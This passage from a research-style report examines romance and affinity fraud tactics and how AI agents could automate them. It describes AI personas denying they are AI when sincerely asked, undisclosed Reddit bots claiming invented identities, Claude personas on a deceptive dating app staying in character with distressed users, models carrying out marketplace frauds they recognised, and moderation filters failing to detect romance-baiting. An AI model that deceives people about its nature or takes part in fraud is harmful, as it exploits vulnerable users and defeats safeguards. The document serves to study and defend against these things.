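Whitty explains the repeated payments using the idea of a near win, from research on gambling. A near win is a failure that looks close to success, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine, and some researchers think it encourages people to keep playing. In romance fraud, for example, a victim buys a plane ticket for the partner, who then claims to have had an accident on the way to the airport. The meeting seemed only hours away, so paying the hospital bill looks like the last step before it.

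A woman called Pam sent money, dressed up and took a £50 taxi to meet a man who did not arrive. Other women travelled to Ghana to sign for money and gold. Armed men held them there for days before showing them some of the money and letting them sign a document. Back in Britain, the women kept paying until the police told them about the fraud.

The interviews fit the near-win idea, but they don't test it. Victims may also continue because of the money they have already spent, which economists call the sunk cost effect. If near wins matter, someone who had paid little but had nearly met the partner should be eager to continue, while sunk costs would have more effect on someone who had paid a great deal without ever coming close. Whitty's interviewees had usually experienced both near wins and sunk costs. Another, simpler explanation is that a person who believes a fiancé is in hospital has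 a good reason to pay, whatever happened before.

The idea of near wins may be most useful for explaining why some people move from one fraudster to another. Some of the men Whitty interviewed paid small sums to one persona after another, apparently hoping the next would be real. One man had fallen for romance fraud more than 40 times.

### Fraudsters who come back

Learning the truth does not always end the fraud. Whitty writes at one point that most victims whom the police had told about the fraud went back to the same fraudster or to a new one, but elsewhere says only that some did. Some victims also felt unable to give up the relationship even after they knew it was false.

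A fraudster who returns can admit the deception and claim to have since fallen in love. This accounts for the victim's evidence of deception and restores the relationship, which many victims miss more than the money. Another method is recovery fraud, such as the offer Simon received to put him in touch with the Secret Service. Some of Whitty's interviewees heard from people posing as West African police, who said they had caught the criminal and would release the victim's money for a couple of thousand pounds. The UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency said these messages came from the original fraudster.

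Fraudsters also sell one another "sucker lists" of people who have already paid. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan treat the sale as the end of the first fraudster's script, because someone else will make the next approach. The victim may then face another fraud by a stranger who knows they have paid before.

### Coercive control and errors of judgement

Some criminologists compare romance fraud with domestic abuse, particularly coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through a pattern of behaviour. Elisabeth Carter argues that fraudsters would frighten people away if they openly demanded money at first, so they give victims a sense of control while manipulating their emotions and what they hear. Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards interviewed 21 victims and compared their accounts with a list of nine types of psychological abuse. They found eight of the nine,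 according to Lazarus and colleagues, including isolation, degradation and affection that depended on compliance.

Other studies in the crime script also describe fraudsters asking victims to keep the relationship secret, demanding to know how they spend their time, falling silent to make them anxious, and threatening to leave or to harm themselves. In Pam's case, the man broke off the relationship and then resumed it, and she sent the money.

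The finding of eight types is less striking because one is economic abuse, which researchers are almost certain to find among people who have lost money to fraud. Nothing suggests that the team compared these relationships with others, either. Carter studied a single case. A fraudster abroad also lacks some of an abusive partner's power, since he or she does not live with the victim, who can block the account. Mark left when the pressure became obvious.

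Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kerry Evans developed the rival account for the UK's Office of Fair Trading in 2009. It attributes fraud losses to errors of judgement, such as trusting apparent authority or focusing on the prize. They did not study romance fraud, but Whitty found many of the same errors among her interviewees, who had been deceived by fraudsters posing as generals, doctors and diplomats.

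Victims in Whitty's interviews often asked for proof, so simple carelessness does not explain why they were deceived. The fraudsters sent them boarding passes and official-looking letters. One victim noticed that a Nigerian airline was an odd choice for an American general flying from Iraq to Amsterdam. When she questioned it, the fraudster brought a Nigerian ambassador into the story. Whitty thinks that victims explained away such clues because the doubts were painful. The man who rejected one fraudster after two weeks and believed another for more than a year had the same judgement in both cases, but the one he believed had worked on him for longer.

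The two accounts are partly compatible. Lea and colleagues also say that fraudsters create situations in which people are likely to decide badly, so the coercive-control account describes how fraudsters cause the errors in reasoning that Lea and colleagues identify. The accounts differ more over blame. Tom Sorell and Whitty argue that victims become more responsible for their losses as they ignore more evidence, though they accept that grooming can prevent people from recognising it. On the coercive-control view, a victim who dismisses a friend's warning may be doing what the fraudster has prepared them to do.

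Coercive control best describes romance fraud once a victim has begun to resist and the fraudster turns to threats, silence or blackmail. The early months look more like courtship, in which victims freely do things that would be reasonable if the persona were real. Coercive control describes romance-baiting less well, because fraudsters who follow the manuals try to make investing feel like the target's own choice.

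### Who is missing from the studies

Whitty recruited her 20 interviewees through the police agency and from volunteers in an earlier survey. All but one lived in the UK. Several papers draw on these same interviews, and Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of the 26 studies that Lazarus and colleagues reviewed, so publications that agree do not always rest on independent evidence.

Larger collections exist, but they cover only victims who chose to come forward. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) gathered the stories of 146 social media users and 2,570 abuse reports. The manuals don't depend on victims coming forward, but they are undated, mostly concern Chinese targets, and give instructions without showing how well they worked. None of the ten earlier models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan compared included evidence directly from offenders, and no one has yet tested the pair's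 own script against court files or new interviews.

The most serious gap is in the evidence about people who did not pay. All of Whitty's interviewees hoped to find an ideal partner, but most people on dating sites presumably do too, including those who never answer a fraudster. Without data on such people, researchers cannot tell which features of a fraud cause the losses and which are merely common. Even the four interviewees who kept their money joined the study because they felt victimised. Someone who lost interest after three messages could help show what stops a romance fraud, but would have little reason to contact a victims' website or the police.

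## How affinity fraud borrows the trust of a group

Unlike a romance fraudster, who has to earn one person's trust from nothing, an affinity fraudster starts in or close to a group whose members already trust one another. The fraudster can then reach many victims through people those victims have known for years. Friends and relatives often repeat the story in an affinity fraud, whereas in a romance fraud they are a threat because they may see through the fraudster's story.

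### From joining the group to keeping quiet

Some promoters are real members of the group. The SEC's *Arsalan Rawjani; Trade with Ayasa, LLC (Texas)* (2025) announces charges against an active member and leader of the Ismaili Muslim community in north Texas, who allegedly presented himself there as an expert in options trading. Checking that he was a member would not have protected his investors.

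In Religion Unplugged's *Mormons (And People Of Faith In General)*, Stacie Bosley, who studies fraud at Hamline University, explains that outsiders can also gain access to a religious group through prayer lists, church directories and the contact details of Bible study groups.

The promoter then recruits people the other members respect. Fraudsters call these insiders "songbirds". Some know about the fraud, but others believe in the investment because the promoter makes sure they receive their payments. Unpaid bishops with ordinary day jobs lead Latter-day Saint congregations. Rich Brody, a fraud researcher, says that once a bishop invests, more members follow and ask fewer questions. A songbird who doesn't know about the fraud is probably more useful to the promoter, since he can show people his own returns and has nothing to hide.

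The offer appeals to what the group values. In one case from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on affinity fraud, the promoters said they were building a financial services firm for the Hispanic community. Bosley adds that fraudsters can make a refusal feel like a failure to support the group, and Patrick Mason, a historian of Mormonism, thinks a believer could mistake an offer for a blessing from God. Some promoters ask members to keep the details from outsiders. Brody regards this as a warning sign, but secrecy may seem normal in a community with a history of persecution.

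Early payouts cost the promoter little. Suppose ten members of Doreen Pike's choir invest $20,000 each at 12% a year, so each receives $200 a month. If an eleventh member joins, her $20,000 covers everyone's payments, including her own, for nine months. The first ten can truthfully tell Doreen that their money arrives on time. She may count this as ten separate recommendations, but all ten are evidence only that the promoter still has cash. Choir members tell each other about their payments, so the promoter doesn't have to stage a withdrawal for each target, as the operators of a fake trading site do.

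When the payments stop, victims often try to settle matters within the group instead of going to the authorities, particularly if a respected leader persuaded them to invest. A complaint would embarrass the leader, who may have lost money as well. Mason says that volunteer church leaders may also hesitate to discipline a friend. The delay gives the promoter time to find new investors.

### What membership reveals on both sides

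Anyone who knows that Doreen belongs to a Methodist church can guess, without asking her, that she values tradition, charity and loyalty to fellow members. Another singer in the choir would soon hear that she helps with her grandson's college costs, which nobody could guess from her membership alone.

Such guesses will be wrong for some members, but this matters less than in a romance fraud, where a bad guess can waste weeks of work on one person. A promoter who addresses a whole congregation can succeed by persuading only the members the pitch suits.

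Members also draw conclusions about the promoter. *The optics of fraud*, which is based on existing articles rather than a new test, suggests that victims judge a fraudster's credibility through projection bias, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. Doreen keeps her word because of her faith, so she may expect a fellow Methodist to do the same. She loses money because she misjudges the promoter, whose own guess about her is likely to be right.

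### Ephren Taylor's tour of churches

Ephren Taylor, a minister's son who described himself as a "Social Capitalist", ran a company called City Capital Corporation. He targeted African American Christians with his Building Wealth Tour, a series of seminars for church congregations across the United States. Ebony's *Ephren Taylor Accused by SEC of $11 Million Ponzi Scheme* describes his 2009 stop at New Birth Missionary Baptist Church near Atlanta, where the pastor, Eddie Long, introduced him on a Sunday morning. "Everything he says is based on the word of God," Long told the congregation. Taylor promised to show them how to get wealth and use it to build God's kingdom.

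Taylor sold promissory notes that supposedly funded small businesses, and shares in "sweepstakes machines", computers on which people play games for prizes. The SEC's bulletin describes a scheme that matches his, though it doesn't name him, with 12% to 20% annual interest on the notes and first-year returns of 300% or more on the machines. According to the Department of Justice, he also claimed that 20% of profits went to charity, so churchgoers could believe they were doing good as well as earning money.

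HuffPost's *Ephren Taylor, City Capital charged with fraud* reports that more than 100 people bought the notes and more than 250 bought the machines. The machines offered games for prizes, which seem an odd thing to sell in church, so their popularity may mean that buyers cared more about who was selling than about the product. The promised 300% return could also explain it.

The SEC (2012) alleged that Taylor was running a Ponzi scheme and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars of investors' money on promoting his books, improving his public image and funding his wife's singing career. The SEC said the two offerings raised about $11 million, while the Justice Department later counted more than 400 victims and over $16 million in losses. More than 80 people from Georgia together lost over $2 million.

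Taylor pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to 19 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay $15.6 million in restitution (The Washington Informer, *Ephren Taylor II Is Sentenced to Nearly 20 Years in Ponzi Scheme*). At least one lawsuit targeted a pastor who had endorsed him (Ponzitracker, *"Social Capitalist" Gets 19.5 Years For $16 Million Ponzi Scheme Targeting Churches*).

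### Paid recruiters in Toms River

The SEC brought at least ten affinity fraud complaints in the year to February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Polices Affinity Fraudsters Despite Enforcement Sea Change* (2026). The groups involved included Hindus in the San Francisco Bay Area and Nigerian Americans in Milwaukee.

A larger case followed in August. The SEC's *Leor Moshe, Jacob Goldman, Isaac Odes* (2026) concerns three residents of Toms River, New Jersey. The SEC alleges that between November 2019 and June 2023 Moshe raised about $47 million from more than 87 investors, most of them, like him, active members of Orthodox Jewish communities. He allegedly told them that his company would lend their money to small businesses for short periods and pay them a large fixed return. Instead, the SEC says, he took more than $11 million for himself, and investors lost more than $25 million.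 Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against Moshe on August 13, the day the SEC filed its complaint.

Moshe allegedly paid Goldman and Odes to find investors. They raised more than $23 million, nearly half the total, from at least 25 people, and also negotiated terms and helped collect the money. The SEC accuses Moshe of fraud but charges Goldman and Odes only with breaking broker registration rules. Its case against them doesn't depend on whether they knew anything was wrong, so they could have been either knowing or unwitting songbirds.

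The usual account of early payouts fits this case less well. The SEC identifies only about $850,000 in "Ponzi-like" payments to earlier investors, less than 2% of the money raised. Recommendations from neighbours may have mattered more than a long record of payments.

### Whether shared membership causes the losses

These cases show that fraudsters use group ties, but they cannot show whether the ties make people easier to defraud. Dearden, Jasperson and Miller (2024), in *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization*, surveyed 1,030 people from an online panel balanced to match US Census data. More religious respondents were more likely to choose an "affinity investor", someone from a group they belonged to. General trust in others had a weaker correlation with this choice, and belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve, had no correlation with it.

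A correlation like this has several possible explanations. Religious people may think fellow believers are more honest, or they may want their money to stay in the community. Survey answers also may not reflect what people would do with their savings. And choosing an adviser who shares one's faith is a mistake only if the adviser is dishonest.

Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in December 2008, gave researchers a list of real victims. Emily Owens and Michael Shores used that list to compare US counties in a 2010 working paper, which The Madoff Case's *A Map of Trust* summarises. They measured the strength of Jewish networks in each county by the Jewish share of religious adherents and by the revenue of Jewish non-profits relative to other religious non-profits. They adjusted for income, wealth, education, age and distance from Manhattan and Palm Beach, the centres of Madoff's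 social life.

Counties with stronger Jewish networks had more victims of Madoff's fraud per head. Counties farther from his two bases usually had fewer victims, but distance made little difference where those networks were strong. The link between networks and victims was weaker for non-profit organisations than for individuals, perhaps because organisations often have trustees and consultants who check investments.

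Some of this pattern would appear even if Jewish investors were no more trusting than anyone else. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, point out that Madoff targeted older, wealthier Jewish investors. If he mostly approached Jewish people, more of his victims will be in the places where Jewish people live. The county figures can't separate his choice of targets from their willingness to invest, or show whether they heard about him from friends, community leaders or the charities that had invested with him.

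Gurun and colleagues have stronger causal evidence, but on a different question. They compared areas with many and few Madoff victims before and after the fraud came to light. In areas with more victims, people withdrew more money from other investment advisers and put more into banks. They estimate the extra withdrawals at about $363 billion. The direct victims' losses could explain less than 5% of that amount. The withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, so distrust apparently spread through the same kind of network that had helped Madoff find investors.

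*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examined 376 Ponzi schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012 to see whether affinity frauds do more damage than others. According to court filings and press releases, promoters targeted family and friends in 10.6% of the schemes, people of a particular religion in 10.4%, an ethnic group in 7.2% and clients of a legitimate business in 1.0%. The schemes also targeted older people in 17.0% of cases.

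The reported 46% share of schemes with at least one of these features is too high, because it is the sum of the five percentages and counts some schemes more than once. Since 9.8% of schemes had two or more of the features, the true share can be no higher than about 36%.

Schemes lasted about 20% longer for each additional affinity link, after controlling for the promoter's methods and several other factors. For a scheme of median length, 3.1 years, that is about seven more months. Schemes advertised in the mass media were about 40% shorter. Affinity links had no statistically significant relationship with the amount raised or the share the promoter took, although the paper's abstract suggests a broader advantage. Schemes that paid recruiters or rewarded referrals raised about 60% more money.

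Affinity schemes may last longer because members keep trusting the promoter or are slow to report their suspicions. Some of the difference could also come from how links to a group were measured. Deason and colleagues counted a link only if an SEC document mentioned it, and investigators may learn more about the victims of long-running schemes. The data also exclude promoters whom the SEC never caught.

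It is unclear whether religious places have more fraud. Bosley says that counties with more religious adherents tend to have more of it, and Utah, where many people belong to the same church, had the second-highest rate of Ponzi schemes per head in the data from Deason and colleagues. But in their main comparison of states, which adjusted for population and other differences, states with more religious adherents had fewer schemes. Bosley also doesn't know whether marginalised groups are more easily deceived or whether fraudsters approach them more often.

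### AI accounts that pass as members

An AI agent that people think is human can falsely claim to belong to a church or to have grown up in an immigrant community, and a group that meets online may have no easy way to check. One operator could also run several accounts that vouch for the same investment, and so would not need to recruit songbirds.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the forum's moderators, some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience or identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

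*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025, draft) covers four months from November 2024. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, an AI model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style and unwritten norms. For each reply, the system wrote 16 candidates, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before it went online.

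The team replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The personalised replies did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. The draft reports that no user suggested that AI might have written the comments.

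These results are strong evidence that AI accounts can argue well without being noticed, but much weaker evidence about whether posing as a group member helps them persuade people. The replies trained to sound like the forum did worst of the three, so imitating a group's way of writing may not help much. But that condition used a different model from the other two, which could explain the gap. The draft doesn't mention the invented identities, and the team didn't vary them at random, so the results cannot show whether posing as a survivor or a counsellor made a reply more persuasive. Awarding a delta also involves no money, and people come to this forum to have their opinions challenged, while a churchgoer targeted by affinity fraud has not asked to be persuaded to invest.

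The experiment drew strong objections when the moderators made it public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that users had not consented to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would take legal action, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The moderators feared that publishing the results would encourage more such experiments.

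The university initially stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a spokesperson later said the ethics committee's assessments were not legally binding and that it would adopt a stricter review process. The researchers decided not to publish. According to The Decoder, they had defended the work as a way to understand and resist AI manipulation. The Decoder puts the number of AI comments at 1,783.

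Their defence is partly reasonable, because people who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than they would be online. But it doesn't justify the invented identities, whose effect the experiment was not designed to measure. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content, so a person must have approved these claims.

Researchers could test whether people trust an agent more when it claims to share their religion. Volunteers would discuss the same fictional investment with the same agent, which would randomly claim to share their religion, claim a different one or mention none. The researchers could then compare how much of a pretend budget people invested and how many asked for documents first, and explain the deception afterwards.

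An assistant that openly presents itself as AI could still borrow a group's trust if a respected member recommended it. Suppose that after the Sunday service, Doreen's minister introduces a free budgeting assistant he has used and likes. He doesn't know that the company earns a commission when the assistant suggests certain annuities, and Doreen doesn't ask because she assumes he has checked.

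## What happens when an AI agent runs the romance fraud

Romance fraud is carried out mostly through text messages, which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can write. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of staff found targets and built trust, which is mostly this kind of work. The other 13% were senior staff who took the money, laundered it, managed the operation or ran its technical systems. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to fraud labour in general, but the figure comes from one division, and others may split the work differently.

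### How the compounds use language models

In late 2024 the researchers began asking insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers pasted in rough drafts and asked for a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also used the model to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to draft replies from a target's chat history. At least three-quarters of the 34 described such language tools, and a similar share described face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as generating varied opening messages or having one worker use a model to answer several targets at once.

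All 145 insiders in the study said that senior human specialists took over for the last stage, when it was time to extract large sums. A mistake at that point could waste weeks of work, and the specialist might have to improvise if the target resisted. None of the insiders knew of a compound that had completely automated trust-building, let alone the whole fraud. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the money even if models take over the earlier stages.

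A more recent account suggests that the earlier stages have moved partly in that direction. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American companies' AI models. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month.

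Nobody can carry on a hundred attentive conversations at once, so the software presumably generated most of the text. Koorimannil had four days to make each target fall in love, while other insiders described taking weeks or months. Most of the 50,000 must have dropped out after a few messages. The compound still used forced labour, and supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks.

### A week with two strangers

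Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust without a worker by having volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days. The volunteers thought that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both strangers were human. One stranger was an AI agent, and the other was a person the researchers had recruited at the first author's university.

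Thirty-two volunteers started and 10 withdrew, which left 14 women and 8 men. They came from 12 countries and ranged in age from 18 to over 65. Each agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Both partners had a persona of the opposite sex to the participant and a plan for each day based on fraudsters' manuals and victims' chats. The researchers allowed friendship but not romance.

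The agent ran on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Additional software gave it a memory of earlier days, let it start conversations, and made its messages look like ordinary texting.

After the week, participants rated both partners on three established questionnaires about trust and connection. The AI partner scored higher overall (p = 0.007), on emotional trust (p = 0.004), and on how connected people felt in conversation (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale designed for online relationships (p = 0.085), but those two differences did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

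On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app. The request stood in for a fraudster asking a target to install a fake investment platform. Forty-six percent of participants complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's.

Participants had also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than to the person. One called it a very good listener who made them feel heard. Another said the contact was "almost addictive", and Judy told Whitty something similar about her nightly chats with a fraudster.

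Some participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly whether it was using AI to answer and accepted its story about typing between work projects. The agent once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself a second time, but simple excuses about being forgetful were enough to restore trust.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, because oddities that people had explained away now looked like obvious signs. Participants also had an easier task than someone who meets a single stranger online, because they could compare two partners and knew that exactly one was an AI.

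### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

With 22 participants, 46% and 18% correspond to about ten people and four. The paper reports the difference as significant, but that depends on how much the two groups overlap, because every participant received both requests. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If one of them refused the AI's, it rises to about 0.07. The trust scores are stronger evidence than the installations.

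The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have had more use for a productivity app. Having each partner recommend each app to half the participants would have removed this problem.

The human partners had six hours of training over two days and took part as part of their normal work. Workers in a compound may have months of practice, and they face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that their human partners probably did worse than real fraudsters would. The experiment therefore shows that an AI agent outperformed beginners, but it is still unknown whether it would outperform a practised fraudster.

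It is also unclear whether the AI earned more trust through what it wrote or because it wrote more. A person with other things to do cannot give a stranger's day as much attention as software can. The distinction matters for explaining the result, but a fraudster would benefit either way, since a model can supply constant attention cheaply.

The ten people who withdrew made up almost a third of those who started. They cited lack of time or interest, and many real targets also escape because they lose interest. The researchers required 15 minutes of conversation a day, which kept the remaining participants talking through the early period when a real target might have stopped replying. Participants also met both strangers through a university study, which gave them some reason to assume the strangers were safe. But the researchers point out that people recruited through a university are probably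 more familiar with technology than the average target, so others might be easier to deceive.

No money was at stake in the experiment. Installing a free app is a small favour, closer to the bottle of perfume a fraudster asks for first than to the savings he asks for later. The experiment also lasted only a week, which is short compared with most romance frauds, so it cannot show whether an agent would keep its story consistent for six months. But a scam compound might not need an agent to do that, because a senior specialist takes over once the target trusts the persona.

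### Why safeguards did not catch it

AI companies say their models should admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues tested this by giving their agent's human persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They then challenged each model in five ways, 20 times each, from simply asking whether it was a bot to objecting that the deception was unethical. The models kept to the human persona in all 300 conversations.

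The failure came from an ordinary feature. Companies let their customers assign a character to a model, and many do so for games, fiction or customer service. The researchers used this feature to tell the models to appear human, and the models complied even when the person asking plainly wanted the truth. These models are now old, but newer ones have failed in the same way outside the laboratory, as the dating-app case below shows.

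The second safeguard the team tested was the moderation filter, a separate program that checks text for harmful content. They tried three that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Ethical rules prevented them from sending real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 artificial ones. Each covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on romance-baiting checked 40% of the conversations for realism.

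| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Romance-baiting** | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| **Tax fraud** | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| **Online shopping fraud** | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| **Ordinary chat** | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged a few of the romance-baiting conversations, but the researchers found that every flag was a mistake and put the true detection rate at zero. In one case, a filter classed a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. There were many opportunities for error because each conversation ran 210 to 350 turns, and a conversation counted as flagged if a single message set off the filter.

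OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive or toxic language, which explains why they also missed the tax and shopping frauds. Llama Guard covers some crimes and did well when the text contained threats or suspicious payments. Romance-baiting contained nothing for it to flag, because each message on its own was kind.

The test was hard for the filters because the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. A filter might do better once that request comes, although by then a person may have taken over from the model. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot be expected to tell a fraudster's "did you sleep well?" from a friend's. The sign of fraud is in how the whole relationship develops, which the three filters did not examine.

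### A dating app where most of the profiles were AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that exploited these weaknesses commercially. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Anthropic's Claude models talked with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user, or roughly seven a day.

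About three in four of the profiles that American users swiped through were AI, and users had no way to tell which. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio had hired as gig workers. These workers did what Claude could not, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. A smaller AI model from another company suggested three replies to the worker, who tapped one.

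The income came from the conversations, because messaging and matching used up an allowance that users refilled by buying in-app coins. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Its software also faked likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

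This is romance fraud, since a feigned relationship brought in money, but it is not much like the frauds that Whitty studied. The personas did not need to invent an emergency, such as an accident on the way to the airport, to get money. Every message used up some of the allowance, so the studio profited from keeping people talking whether or not anyone asked them for anything. Anthropic does not report how much users spent or how many paid.

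The studio was a deployer and, as expected of one, took many modest payments. It also created thousands of false identities, which was less expected. As a foreign company selling through a series of differently named apps, it may have thought the legal risk was small. The line between the criminal case and the deployer case depends on how easily authorities can enforce the law against a company, as well as on what the company sells.

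Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The company explains that the instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that Claude could not see the deception or the charges from inside a conversation. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the model had been instructed never to admit to being automated, although it could not tell whether users already knew that it was.

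In a small number of sampled cases, the reasoning Claude wrote before replying did identify the harm, but the replies stayed in character, even with users who had disclosed a serious illness or were in acute distress. Better detection inside the model would therefore not be enough unless it also changed the reply.

Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to other AI companies and to Apple and Google. It also mentions a smaller case from 2025, in which someone offered other fraudsters a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages. These cases show that such businesses exist but give little idea of how common they are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found and can observe only the use of its own models.

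### What an automated fraud costs

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed thought the main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers cost less than commercial models. But *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimates that mid-sized open-source models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, would cut the cost of a romance fraud by more than 90% compared with human labour. Both could be right, since the interviews ended in 2025 and concerned more expensive commercial models.

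The researchers built an artificial online environment with a dating site, a social network and webmail, and ran 19 models in it ten times each. A run succeeded if the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer and gave payment details. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that all 21 successful runs, 11% of the total, used open-source models. Some very small models were not capable enough to finish. The leading closed models, which people can use only through the companies that make them, generally stopped earlier. Francis and colleagues conclude that these models' safety features are robust against this kind of fraud.

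A successful run cost about $0.20 in model use. The average for all runs was about $0.30, so each success cost closer to $2.70 if failures are included. A criminal would soon stop using the models that failed, so $0.20 is the more realistic figure for model use alone.

But the simulated targets were programmed to comply, so the $0.20 covers reaching a request for money when nobody hesitates, loses interest or asks for a video call. Real conversations would last longer, and most would bring in no money. The figure also excludes other expenses, such as the identity documents used to set up a profile. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that these often cost $70 to $100, several hundred times as much as the model. One profile can be used on many targets, but if a dating site keeps banning profiles after a few conversations, replacing them could cost more than running the model.

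The success rate may be lower than criminals could achieve. Francis and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and tools, and did not try to defeat any model's safeguards. Someone who spent a month improving a single open-source model would probably do better than 11%.

### When commercial models refuse

Leading models resisted romance fraud in the cost study, but Claude took part in millions of messages in the dating-app case. The results probably differ because the models had to carry out different amounts of the fraud. In the cost study, one agent had to go as far as asking for a bank transfer, whereas the dating-app personas only had to chat while the app collected the money.

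Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fits this explanation. In its fraud tests, 88.5% of models' responses were of little practical use, because the models declined or gave only general information. Between 5% and 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of these came from open models with weakened or removed safeguards. These results concern help with recognisable fraud, and a friendly message to a lonely person isn't recognisable as fraud unless the model knows its purpose.

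Models sometimes carry out a fraud even when they recognise it. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models as sellers in a simulated marketplace fraud, where the aim was to get a buyer to pay in advance. The models took part in 1,004 of 1,200 conversations, and the buyer paid in 737. Grok refused all 120 of its conversations. Anthropic's Sonnet took part in all 120 of its conversations and obtained payment in 78, having recognised the fraud in 65 of them. Opus, a more capable Anthropic model, took part in 113 and obtained payment in only 25, but it had recognised the fraud in all 25.

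The exchanges were short, usually over by the third turn, and selling goods is a more ordinary task than faking love. They still weaken the idea that leading commercial models are safe from misuse by fraudsters in general. The finding by Francis and colleagues holds for one type of fraud, in one environment, when a single agent runs it from beginning to end.

### Who becomes worth defrauding

Cheaper conversation could change whom fraudsters pursue. Suppose a compound spends $30 of labour on each target before asking for money, and one target in 50 pays. It has to take $1,500 from each person who pays to cover the labour. If a model cuts the labour cost by 90%, $150 is enough. People with modest savings, whom the compounds now drop, would become profitable targets.

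The same change could make frauds harder to recognise. Francis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that obvious, mass-produced messages efficiently find susceptible people. Sceptics ignore them, so fraudsters do not waste time on people who will never pay. Screening out sceptics matters less when a wasted conversation costs a few cents, and fraudsters could then afford to use a more believable approach with everyone.

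Slow replies and an early request for a video call would probably have protected Doreen Pike from the scam compound. An AI agent, though, could keep answering her for months at almost no cost. When she asked to see the man's face, the operator could pay someone to make the call, as the dating-app studio did.

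## Does knowing a person's values make persuasion stronger?

The AI agent in Gressel and colleagues' experiment earned strangers' trust within a week, without months of stored conversations. This casts some doubt on the threat model's assumption that a value profile makes an agent more dangerous. If a good general approach works on almost everyone, a profile might add very little. Researchers have tested this mainly with political arguments, and the gain from a profile is usually small when an agent uses it only to choose what to say.

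### Measuring what a profile adds

The gain from a profile is the effect of a message written with it minus the effect of a message written without it. Measuring either effect requires a control group that receives no persuasive message, because some people would have changed their minds or given money anyway.

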